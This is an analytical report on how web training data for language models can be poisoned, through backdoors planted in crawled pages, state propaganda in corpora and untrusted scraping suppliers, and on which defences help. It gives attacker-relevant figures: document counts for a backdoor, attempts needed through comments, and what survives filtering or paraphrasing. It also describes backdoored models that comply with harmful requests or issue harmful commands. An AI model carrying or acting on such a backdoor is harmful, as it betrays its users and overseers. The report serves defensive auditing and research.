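The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern for a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Fine-tuning experiments also showed it for a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

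*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl at over 300 billion pages and probably more than 100 trillion tokens, so 420,000 tokens would be about four in every billion.

People often read too much into the figure of 250 documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the result doesn't show 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour in a frontier model. Microsoft's corpus was also more than 100 times the size of the largest one in the experiment. Still, the number of documents needed stayed flat while the amount of clean text grew more than twentyfold, so 250 is a reasonable planning figure for the simplest kind of backdoor.

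Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would last through realistic post-training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor that switched languages. In the earlier experiments, which are a rough guide for gibberish backdoors, the effect clearly lasted with a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. Souly's 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, which is between those two amounts.

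### How many attempts get through

All these experiments put the poison directly into the training data. An outside attacker would have to get it there through the web, and HalfLife, a method that Graf and colleagues developed, estimates how often that would succeed. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts text) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Each probability applies only to the cases that passed the previous step. Graf and colleagues applied the method to public comments. To avoid interfering with real websites, they took pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering steps used to build Dolma 3. The table shows the three filtering stages separately.

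| Step | Share that passes | Share of all attempts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes general rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. At an overall success rate of 0.13%, getting 250 documents into the corpus takes roughly 190,000 attempts. Automated posting could make that many, as Graf and colleagues say, but a defender shouldn't treat the figure as the number of attempts a backdoor requires.

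One reason is that the count includes attempts on randomly chosen pages, nearly all of which have no comments. About 4% of the comments that appear on a page would get into the corpus, so 250 inclusions correspond to about 6,300 posted comments. This smaller number is more relevant to a platform looking for signs of such a campaign.

Other omissions make the estimate overstate the attacker's chances. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429, or 23%, accepted comments from people without an account. HalfLife also leaves out moderation and spam filters that aren't visible in a saved page. The sample consisted of pages Common Crawl had already fetched, so the estimate doesn't include the chance that a crawler returns after the comment appears. If that chance were 0.2, the attacker would need five times as many attempts.

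The biggest mismatch between the two studies is the length of the text. The poisoned documents in Souly's experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. So 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in 250 of Souly's documents. Neither study shows whether short comments inside longer pages would work as well as whole documents.

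HalfLife can also rule out a route for planted text. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Advertising networks fill the slots only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl doesn't run it. Even when a browser did, most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames whose text the crawler couldn't read.

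### Whether the effect lasts

Graf and colleagues also tested how comments in the training data affect a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing comments that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the answer the attacker wanted, compared with a clean model of the same size.

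When comments made up 0.1% of the training tokens, they raised this preference by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. After instruction tuning on clean data, the increase fell to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

The trend is less clear at the lowest rate, 0.001%. Before instruction tuning, the effect grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The larger models trained on more text, and so on more planted comments in total, which fits Souly's finding that the number matters. After instruction tuning, the effect was between 1.5 and 4.2 points, with no steady trend. These averages cover only three pairs of companies, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

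For the largest model, even the lowest rate amounts to about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments. At HalfLife's inclusion rate, an attacker would need nearly 8 million attempts on random pages to get that many comments included, and the finished model would shift by 2.3 points.

In AI agents, which act on a computer instead of only answering questions, the success rate of a planted backdoor by contrast rose with model size. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that issue commands. A backdoor planted in pretraining survived this second step and made the agents issue a harmful command when they encountered the trigger. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

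The success rate also fell sharply with less poison. In one series of tests, when 0.1% of the corpus was poison, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 20% of prompts. At much lower poisoning rates, it did so on about 1% of prompts. The lowest rate still involved 2,500 documents, ten times Souly's figure, so making a model take a harmful action probably requires more planted text than making it produce gibberish. Each of the lower poisoning rates was tested in a single training run.

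The opposite trends may occur because instruction tuning includes many ordinary questions and comparisons, which could weaken a planted preference, but almost never includes a backdoor's trigger. The evidence doesn't settle this, because the planted beliefs in the Zhang and Rando experiments had no trigger yet lasted in models with up to 7 billion parameters. An analyst shouldn't assume that size makes frontier models either safer or more exposed.

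Poison can also make a model slightly worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises as the poisoned share of its training data, ε, increases. The relative rise, Δ, approximately follows a power law:

Δ ≈ C·εᵃ

Here C is a constant, and a is an exponent that is not a whole number and changes with the model's size and how long it has trained. Halder and colleagues prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with ε around the best clean solution, a should generally be 2. If a is 2, removing 90% of the poison would remove 99% of the damage.

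To explain other exponents, the paper analyses a simpler regression model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. A learner that gives those examples more weight also gives the poison more influence. Lower values of a parameter q mean more extreme examples. The exponent is q/(q + 2) if the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, and 2 − 2/q if examples are plentiful. At q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so removing 90% of the poison would remove 68% of the damage in the first case and 90% in the second.

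Partial filtering may therefore protect general quality less than the smooth theory predicts. The result doesn't change the estimate for backdoors, because Halder and colleagues didn't measure them and used larger shares of poisoned data than the attack studies did.

### What a shared snapshot adds

Suppose a crawl has a 20% chance of capturing a particular planted page. Four developers could all download the same snapshot, or each could run an independent crawl with the same chance of capturing the page.

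| Outcome | One shared snapshot | Four independent crawls |
|---|---|---|
| All four developers receive the page | 0.2 | 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 |
| At least one developer receives it | 0.2 | 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59 |
| Expected number of developers that receive it | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With a shared snapshot, either all four developers receive the page or none do. The chance that all four receive it is 125 times as high as with independent crawls, but the average number that receive it is the same. With independent crawls, the chance that at least one developer receives the page is almost three times as high as with a shared snapshot. Independent crawls are therefore better for a government that mainly fears all its models failing at once, and worse for one that can't tolerate a single compromised model.

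The difference between a shared snapshot and independent crawls nearly disappears if the attacker scatters text over many pages. Suppose a backdoor needs 250 captured documents and no pages are filtered out. If the attacker plants 2,000 pages, each crawl captures about 400, so all four developers almost certainly receive enough either way. With 1,000 planted pages, each crawl captures about 200 and almost certainly falls short. Independence matters much only in a narrow range between these page counts. At 1,250 pages, each crawl has about an even chance of capturing 250, and the probability that all four developers receive enough is about 0.5 with a shared snapshot and 0.07 with independent crawls.

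Real crawls aren't independent either, because crawlers tend to visit the same heavily linked sites. If every crawler is sure to visit a page, all four developers collect it even without a shared archive. The 0.0016 figure is therefore a best case for separate crawling.

A planted page has two chances to reach a developer that combines Common Crawl with its own crawl. If each crawl captures the page with probability 0.2, the developer receives it with probability 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. The probability that four such developers all receive it is slightly above 0.2, because all four receive it whenever the Common Crawl snapshot they share contains it.

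Separate crawls offer much better protection if someone tampers with an archive directly. An attacker who altered Common Crawl's stored files could reach everyone who downloaded them afterwards, without planting anything on the web. Corrupting a popular derived corpus before its release would affect its users in the same way. A developer that relied only on its own crawl would receive none of the altered text, and the attacker would have to break into that company separately. A developer with both sources could compare pages captured in each at about the same time, and investigate if many differed.

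### Which defences work against which attacks

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. Carlini and colleagues recommended that datasets made of web addresses include a hash for every item, so that users can discard anything that has changed. Six of the datasets they studied now do this. Checking hashes stops split-view poisoning, but it also discards items with harmless changes, such as resized pictures. Of the 3.3 million original images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Looser hashes that still match after small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can fool them.

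Hashes suit stored snapshots better, because those files shouldn't change. If someone other than the archive's operator also keeps the hashes, users can detect later tampering. Carlini and colleagues also propose public logs of what each dataset contains, similar to the logs that record website security certificates, which would make it hard for a dishonest or compromised supplier to give different users different versions. None of this helps if the page was already hostile when the crawler fetched it, because Common Crawl has no trusted original version of the web to check against.

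Checking whether a domain has changed hands is meant to catch attackers who buy expired sites. Carlini and colleagues searched for past attacks by looking for domains with both a new owner and altered images. Among CC-3M domains with more than ten images, they found only one, which belonged to a company that held domain names and served ads. At least in that dataset, the check produced few false alarms. A corpus builder could apply it before accepting new text from an old domain. It can't detect a hacked site whose owner hasn't changed, or hostile comments on a legitimate one.

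Varying when pages are captured works against edits that moderators soon remove. Carlini and colleagues calculated that copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them from a malicious edit, given an average of 2.5 hours before someone reverts it. They also estimated that holding each snapshot back for a day and applying the moderators' corrections before release would catch 90% of the vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Neither method protects pages that nobody moderates, where a planted comment can stay up until the crawler copies it.

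Comparing snapshots can reveal when text appeared. Graf and colleagues suggest treating a page as higher risk if it has new user comments since the last crawl. But many addresses in each snapshot are new to the archive, so they have no earlier version to compare, and ordinary pages change all the time. Searching for the same new passage or claim on many unrelated sites would be more informative than listing every page that changed, although an attacker could avoid exact matches by varying the wording.

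Quality filters are a weak defence because they hardly check whether a text is true. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found defects in 66.5% of the samples they examined from the data-poisoning service. Yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a public set of filters, compared with 95.0% of real code.

Methods meant to find unusual examples don't do much better. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones, and most of the detectors they tried found none. The best had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of poison found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. The test used fine-tuning data, which is far smaller than a web corpus and should be easier to inspect.

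Even a good filter may only force the attacker to post more comments. If an extra filter caught 90% of planted comments, the attacker would need 1.9 million attempts instead of 190,000. Removing comments during text extraction would nearly close this route, but developers would also lose useful discussions. Websites could help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people can post. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could reach most of them.

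Synthetic rewriting, in which a language model paraphrases web text before training, removes some kinds of poisoned text much more reliably than others. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned pages, about 1% of the gibberish passages survived, compared with 65% of the claims that one company was better than another. Rewriting is therefore useful against backdoors that depend on strange strings of characters, but much less useful against plausible falsehoods, because a faithful paraphrase is supposed to preserve what the original text claims.

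In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data that carried a hidden preference, for instance for the United Kingdom, without openly stating it. The preference survived even when another model paraphrased every answer in the data, and ten other ways of cleaning the data also failed to stop it reliably. The attack's success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, whereas in Souly's experiments it depended on the number of poisoned examples. The result is therefore more worrying for a company that buys a whole fine-tuning dataset than for one that filters the web.

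Draganov and colleagues recommend checking where data came from and auditing the finished model, though their audits detected the preference only some of the time. For agents, Hu and colleagues also favour monitoring actions. A planted command has to run before it can do damage, so a security system can block it without knowing the trigger or finding the poisoned documents. Monitoring actions doesn't help with a false belief that appears only in the model's answers.

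Common Crawl's openness helps both attackers and auditors. An attacker can look up whether the crawler captured a planted page and run the page through published filters. Auditors can do the same, which is how Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found the 564 documents, and anyone who later discovers a hostile site can search old snapshots for it. A private crawl gives the attacker less feedback, but only its owner can search it for planted text.

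Developers could test their own exposure to planted text. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that developers add harmless backdoors to large training runs at several known rates and check which ones survive to the finished model. This would show how much planted text it takes to backdoor a frontier model, and whether post-training removes the effect.

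## Checking for state propaganda in the shared text

A government can influence a model's answers with propaganda meant only for human readers. State news outlets publish huge amounts of text, usually without a paywall, and crawlers collect it as ordinary news, so the publisher needs no access to a developer's systems. The text also needs no trigger, because it can affect the answer to any question on its subject. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, liken this influence to poisoning but point out that it doesn't require intent. Censorship adds to it by removing criticism from the web.

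An auditor first matches known state-media text against a public corpus and measures how much of the corpus it makes up in each language. The auditor then tests whether training on such text changes a model's answers, and compares a finished model's answers across languages.

### Finding and counting the text

The simplest way to find state media is by web address. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, compiled 1,183 addresses of state outlets and searched for them in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2. They found 118 million pages, or 58 million without repeats. Their list includes public broadcasters such as the BBC, so they used ratings from the State Media Monitor database to separate government-controlled outlets from independent ones. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

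| Language | State media's share of pages | Controlled outlets' share of those | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| English (2025) | 0.19% | 93% | 0.18% |

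State media's share of pages is highest in languages with little other text online. It is only 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese.

Controlled outlets grew only slightly as a share of all English pages, from about 0.14% in 2013 to 0.18% in 2025. Their share of English state-media pages rose much more, from 39% to 93%, because state media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%. Much of the recent rise in their share of state-media pages came from independent broadcasters blocking crawlers.

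The label "controlled" also covers US government broadcasters, including Voice of America, which State Media Monitor reclassified in 2025. They account for about 9.2 million of the English pages, more than Russia's 8.3 million. With the 2022 ratings, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

Searching by address misses copies on other sites. Waight and colleagues therefore matched the text itself. They collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. They compared these with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a corpus derived from Common Crawl, and counted a match when the cosine similarity of the five-word sequences was at least 0.2. If an article has n different sequences, a web page has N, and they share m, and no sequence repeats, the similarity is:

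m / √(n·N)

Two texts with 500 sequences each count as a match if they share at least 100. A page that contains a whole article still matches if it is up to 25 times as long as the article, so menus and advertisements rarely prevent a match.

The method matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site. Those matches make up about 0.2% of the corpus, the same share that Li and colleagues found by checking web addresses, although the two studies used different corpora and lists of outlets. At least for Chinese, an audit that checks only web addresses could miss most of the state's text.

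### From training text to answers

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2 13B, an older open model from Meta originally trained on very little Chinese text, on up to 64,000 more documents. They used scripted news for one version, other state-controlled news with similar topics and dates for another, and general Chinese web pages for a third. They then gave every version the same instruction tuning in English. Finally, they used GPT-4o to compare the three versions' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version that had no extra Chinese text.

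After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two sets of documents had a smaller effect in the same direction. The comparison with other state-controlled news suggests that scripted articles have an effect beyond that of Chinese news in general. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those that share written characters with Chinese, such as Japanese.

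The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The scripted news came last in training, and later text tends to have more influence. A commercial developer would mix the scripted news with trillions of other tokens and do far more post-training.

Because outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, the researchers tested what five OpenAI and Anthropic models had memorised. They gave each model the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state text. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, which was at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The state phrases were harder to predict on average, so stock wording is unlikely to explain these completions.

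The last step is to ask the same questions in two languages. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the Chinese and English versions of each question. They read both answers in one language, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions on other subjects, they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to chance. When a language model judged the answers, the share was higher for larger models. It was 84.0% for GPT-4o compared with 72.6% for GPT-3.5, and 88.2% for Claude Opus compared with 68.8% for Claude Sonnet.

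Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison for 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. The less press freedom a country had, the more answers in its language tended to favour those in power, relative to answers in English. Good Authority, a political science site, reports the same pattern across 38 countries for GPT-5.5, a newer model.

A gap between languages could have causes other than state media. People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China for other reasons, and English text may be unusually critical. The 37-country pattern held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison, so a peculiarity of English is a less likely explanation. But the pattern is still a correlation, and the case for state influence also depends on the matching and training results.

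### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network falls between ordinary propaganda and poisoning. It consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year, yet one of its English sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. Several research groups suspect that the network targets search engines and AI models, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

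NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. It asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim and 56 linked to Pravda articles. NewsGuard counted an answer as a repetition even if it also urged caution.

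Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, each four times from each of two cities. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to Pravda sites, and only four of those used the link to support the claim. None of the 34 came from the three questions about widely reported claims. The researchers blame data voids, topics on which reliable outlets have published so little that a search mostly finds propaganda.

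The wording of the questions probably explains a good part of the gap between the two audits. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although Ukraine's president had not banned it. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had, which makes it easier for a chatbot to answer no. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. However, their own sample is small, and they wrote five of the 13 questions to match specific claims in Pravda stories, which made links to those stories more likely.

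A propagandist can also fill a data void on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues accept this but argue that a network with that aim would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda republishes almost everything. Sadeghi, who co-wrote NewsGuard's original audit, adopted the term "data void" three months later in *AI and Data Voids* (2025), which describes how propaganda exploits gaps in online information.

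Four studies from 2026 used larger or more specialised samples:

- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, generated 6,000 questions automatically from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, and put them to five models.
- The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).
- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on topics with little or no mainstream coverage.
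- Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, a NATO-accredited centre's study, recorded which sources four AI search assistants cited about Latvia's election.

| Study | Answers | Repeated or supported the claims | Cited state-linked sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 450 | 33.55% | 12% (Pravda) |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | 5% | 8% (Pravda) |
| Demos, via InternetUA | 3,000 | About one in six | Not reported |
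| GDI | 128 per model on contested matters | 70% and 71% | Not reported |
| Greene and Shapiro | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% | Rare |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 | Not measured; answers generally factual | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

The rates differ mainly because the studies used different kinds of questions. Greene and Shapiro's figure is the best estimate for questions about Kremlin narratives in general, and they found even lower rates for ordinary questions about Ukraine. GDI's figure applies to the hardest cases, and two models aren't enough to show how common the failure is.

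The Latvian results don't fit the data-void explanation well. Assistants cited hostile-state sources most often on well-documented topics, and the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations. Openly Russian state media and institutions dominated the citations, so blocking Pravda sites would have removed very few of them.

### Pretraining or live search

A chatbot can draw on what its model learned in training or on web pages it retrieves before answering. NewsGuard and Alyukov's team both tested chatbots with web search. Alyukov's team left it to each chatbot whether to search, according to their appendix. Neither audit can therefore show how much of the repetition came from pretraining.

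Dates can sometimes show whether a chatbot got a claim from its training data or from a web search. In a NewsGuard audit, one chatbot produced the claim that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, citing a Pravda article from 20 February 2025. The audit came out about two weeks later, far too soon for a developer to have pretrained a model on that article and released it, so the chatbot must have found the article by searching.

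Common Crawl's records also suggest that search was the main route in early 2025. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found only 37 articles from the network in the archive in November 2024. A year later there were about 40,000 in English. Developers' own crawlers could have collected more.

The evidence is too weak to support DFRLab's claim that those 40,000 pages will "almost certainly" skew future models. That number is about 0.002% of the page count of one recent snapshot, and filters would remove many of those pages.

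DFRLab also tested whether a model had memorised Russian propaganda. It gave a version of Llama 3.1 405B without post-training the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had captured that article at least 17 times in 2023. It had also captured nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the same test recovered none of that text. Models memorise only a small part of their training data, so this doesn't prove that Meta had excluded the site.

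Page design can also affect whether propaganda gets into the archive. Many sites in Glassbridge, a pro-China network, load their articles with JavaScript. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, and the archived pages that DFRLab checked contained no article text. Press releases on the same network loaded normally, and the model could reproduce some of them.

To isolate the effect of search, Li and colleagues gave four models state-media articles to read before asking which country owned various disputed territories. The models' answers then agreed less with Wikipedia in eight of 16 set-ups and more in two. Giving the models Wikipedia articles instead raised agreement in seven of eight set-ups, but that comparison is partly circular because the answers were also scored against Wikipedia. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may handle conflicting sources better.

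An auditor can ask a current chatbot every question several times with search off and again with search on. Any consistent difference comes from search. The answers without search reflect the combined effects of pretraining and post-training.

The remedy depends on how the propaganda reaches the model. If it comes through search, the developer can immediately exclude or downrank a site, or label it as state media. GDI suggests maintaining an up-to-date exclusion list, but NewsGuard warns that the Pravda network keeps adding domains and that its claims also appear at their original sources. The claims can also spread through trusted sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia contributors citing Pravda articles.

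None of this removes what a model has already learned. Developers have to filter or reweight pretraining text before training, or add independent text in the affected language. DFRLab calls full retraining the only fix once text is in the weights. That is probably too strong, since instruction tuning weakened planted preferences in experiments by Graf and colleagues, though it didn't reliably remove them. Deleting all state media would remove more than a sixth of FineWeb-2's Uyghur pages, along with some of the text models need to describe what governments claim.

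### What an audit can establish about a closed model

The state media in Common Crawl's archive is available to OpenAI and Anthropic, but outsiders can't tell how much of it the companies' filters keep. Tests of a finished model can show whether it completes distinctive state phrases, favours a government more in one language than in another, or cites state outlets when it uses its search tool. These tests can't measure what share of the training data came from the state.

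An auditor could report that a US model has learned from text the Chinese state distributed, and that it answers questions about China more favourably when asked in Chinese. To report that the text caused the difference, the auditor would need the developer to train comparable models with and without it. To allege deliberate poisoning, the auditor would also need evidence of intent, such as instructions to the people who placed the text.

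Matching can produce false alarms, because a matched page may be a foreign news report that quotes a state article, or a harmless story about sport. In CulturaX, pages about football and the weather matched state-coordinated text at about the overall rate of 1.64%, so a match alone isn't enough to identify propaganda.

A small error rate matters more when the text being searched for is rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of pages from controlled outlets and wrongly flags 1% of all other pages. In English, where 0.18% of pages come from controlled outlets, it would flag about 1.2% of pages, and only 14% of those flags would be correct. In Uyghur, where the share is 10.4%, 91% of flags would be correct. An auditor who applied the classifier to English without checking a sample by hand would report more than six times the true share.

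Chatbot tests have their own sources of error. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini's repeated answers to the same question disagreed 17% of the time on whether a false claim was true, so running a short list of questions once can give a misleading rate. Scoring also needs care, because an answer that quotes a false claim to refute it contains the same words as one that endorses it.

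## Vetting the companies that sell scraped data

Even if a website's text is sound, a dishonest or hacked scraping provider could alter it before delivering it to a developer. If several developers bought from that provider, they could all receive the altered version.

### What the companies sell

Websites recognise many crawlers by their internet addresses. A site can look up whether an address belongs to a home broadband company or a data centre, and hardly anyone reads the web from a data centre. *The Smart TV in Your LivingRoom Is a Node* (buchodi, 2026), an analysis for the security firm Include Security, names Cloudflare, DataDome and HUMAN among the services that slow down or block requests from known cloud addresses. Many sites now also check details of the visitor's browser and behaviour, according to Valentin Ghita of the Romanian provider Anonymous Proxies, interviewed in Proxyway's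 *Proxy Market News* (2026).

Scraping providers sell ways around these checks, or pages they have already collected.

| Product | What the customer gets | Who connects to the website | Could the provider alter the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready dataset or archive | Files of pages collected earlier | The provider | Yes |
| Unblocking service | A page fetched on request | The provider | Yes |
| Search results | Links and extracts from a search engine | The provider | Yes, and it could also drop or reorder links |
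| Proxy access | A relay for the customer's own crawler | The customer's crawler, through the relay | Not on an encrypted page, if the crawler checks the site's certificate |

Proxy access is safer because most websites encrypt their pages. The customer's crawler sets up the encryption directly with the website and checks a certificate that proves the site's identity, so the relay can't read the data or change it without being detected. This protection is lost if the customer turns off certificate checks or the page isn't encrypted. With the other three products, the customer has to trust the provider to report accurately what the website sent.

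Sales are growing fastest for the products that require customers to trust the provider most. Alarum Technologies (2025), the Israeli parent of the proxy network NetNut, reported rapid growth in datasets, unblocking and custom scrapers, while its older proxy business was stable or growing.

### How concentrated the market is

Proxyway counts more than 250 active proxy providers and says at least 50 new brands appeared in 2025. The few firms with known revenues differ enormously in size.

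| Company | Base | Revenue | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxylabs | Lithuania | $350 million, annual recurring | July 2026 | Company claim |
| Bright Data | Israel | Over $300 million, annualised | 2025 | Company claim |
| Alarum (NetNut) | Israel | $40.7 million | Full year 2025 | Published results |
| Anonymous Proxies | Romania | About €332,000 | Full year 2025 | Company accounts |

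The Oxylabs figure comes from Dina (2026), *Oxylabs raises $130M from Warburg Pincus at $3.6bn*, and the Alarum figure from Globes' *Alarum Technologies slumps following FBI probe*. The Bright Data figure comes from a post by its chief executive, who also expected revenue to reach $400 million by mid-2026.

The top two figures are annualised, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. Annualised revenue is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a year, which makes a business look bigger if it has just had a good quarter. Alarum's revenue was $13.0 million in the third quarter of 2025, or $52 million annualised, but its actual revenue for the whole year was 22% lower than the annualised figure.

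The market became more concentrated in 2026. In July the US private equity firm Warburg Pincus invested $130 million in Oxylabs at a valuation of about $3.6 billion, which would buy a stake of under 4%. In October Oxylabs, Decodo, Webshare, ScrapingBee and Honeygain came together under one company, Source. *Five of the web's biggest data-scraping brands* (Amir, 2026) also gives $3.6 billion as the value of the whole group, so the July figures may already have covered more than the Oxylabs brand. A developer that had bought from both Oxylabs and Decodo to avoid relying on a single supplier now depends on Source for both.

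Bright Data says that it supports 14 of the top 20 language-model labs, but it names neither the labs nor the ranking. It told Dina the same thing in a September 2026 interview, which adds no independent support. Even if the claim is true, it is weak evidence of how many leading US labs are customers. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon are all in that top 20, at least one of them must be a customer, because only six of the 20 labs aren't, but we can't conclude that more than one is. At least seven of the 14 customers must be other labs, and a global top 20 would be hard to fill without Chinese ones.

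The evidence for Meta is better. CTech's *Bright Data crosses $300 million ARR, eyes $400M by 2026* reports that Meta and X were paying customers of Bright Data while they were suing it for scraping their sites. This shows a commercial relationship, but not that either company bought training data.

There are also fewer independent networks than brands. NetNut let other companies sell its network under their own names, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) expresses high confidence that many popular brands sold it this way. Two developers could therefore choose different suppliers and still receive pages through the same devices.

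### How a television becomes a proxy

A residential proxy is a household internet connection that carries someone else's requests. buchodi examined the software with which Bright Data recruits such connections, particularly on smart televisions. The process works roughly like this:

1. The provider pays an app maker to add a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made block of code, to a game or screensaver.
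2. The app asks the viewer to agree. Petflix, an app for Roku televisions, offers fewer ads to viewers who let Bright Data "occasionally use your device's free resources and IP address" to download public web data.
3. If the viewer accepts, the television waits for requests, even in standby.
4. A customer asks the provider for a page. The provider passes the request to the television, which forwards it to the website from the household's address.
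5. The website sees what looks like a home visitor and sends the page, which travels back through the television and the provider to the customer.

Televisions suit this work because they are always plugged in, have fast connections and attract little attention. The word "occasionally" on the Petflix screen is hard to reconcile with the software's settings, in which buchodi found a default allowance of 200 GB a month over Wi-Fi. That is enough for roughly a million pages at about 190 KB each, the average in Common Crawl's November snapshot. The allowance is a maximum, however, and doesn't show how much traffic a typical television carries.

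No one has shown that Bright Data's network is illegal, and it depends on consent, but how meaningful that consent is remains in dispute. *Nearly Half of LG Smart TV Apps Are Laced with Proxies* (Sutter, 2026), a study for the security firm Spur, found proxy SDKs in 2,058 of 6,038 apps for LG and Samsung televisions, about a third. Most of the SDKs were Bright Data's. Sutter argues that people soon forget a prompt they accepted once with a remote control, and that a child may have accepted it.

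In July 2026, LG told Krebs that a proxy network "is not an intended use for LG smart TVs" and that it would suspend apps whose makers didn't remove the proxy option (Krebs, 2026, *LG to Ban Residential Proxies from Smart TV Apps*). In August, Samsung blocked new apps with proxy software and began removing existing ones, including a game it had once recommended as an Editor's Choice (Keverenge, 2026, *Samsung follows LG in killing Smart TV apps*).

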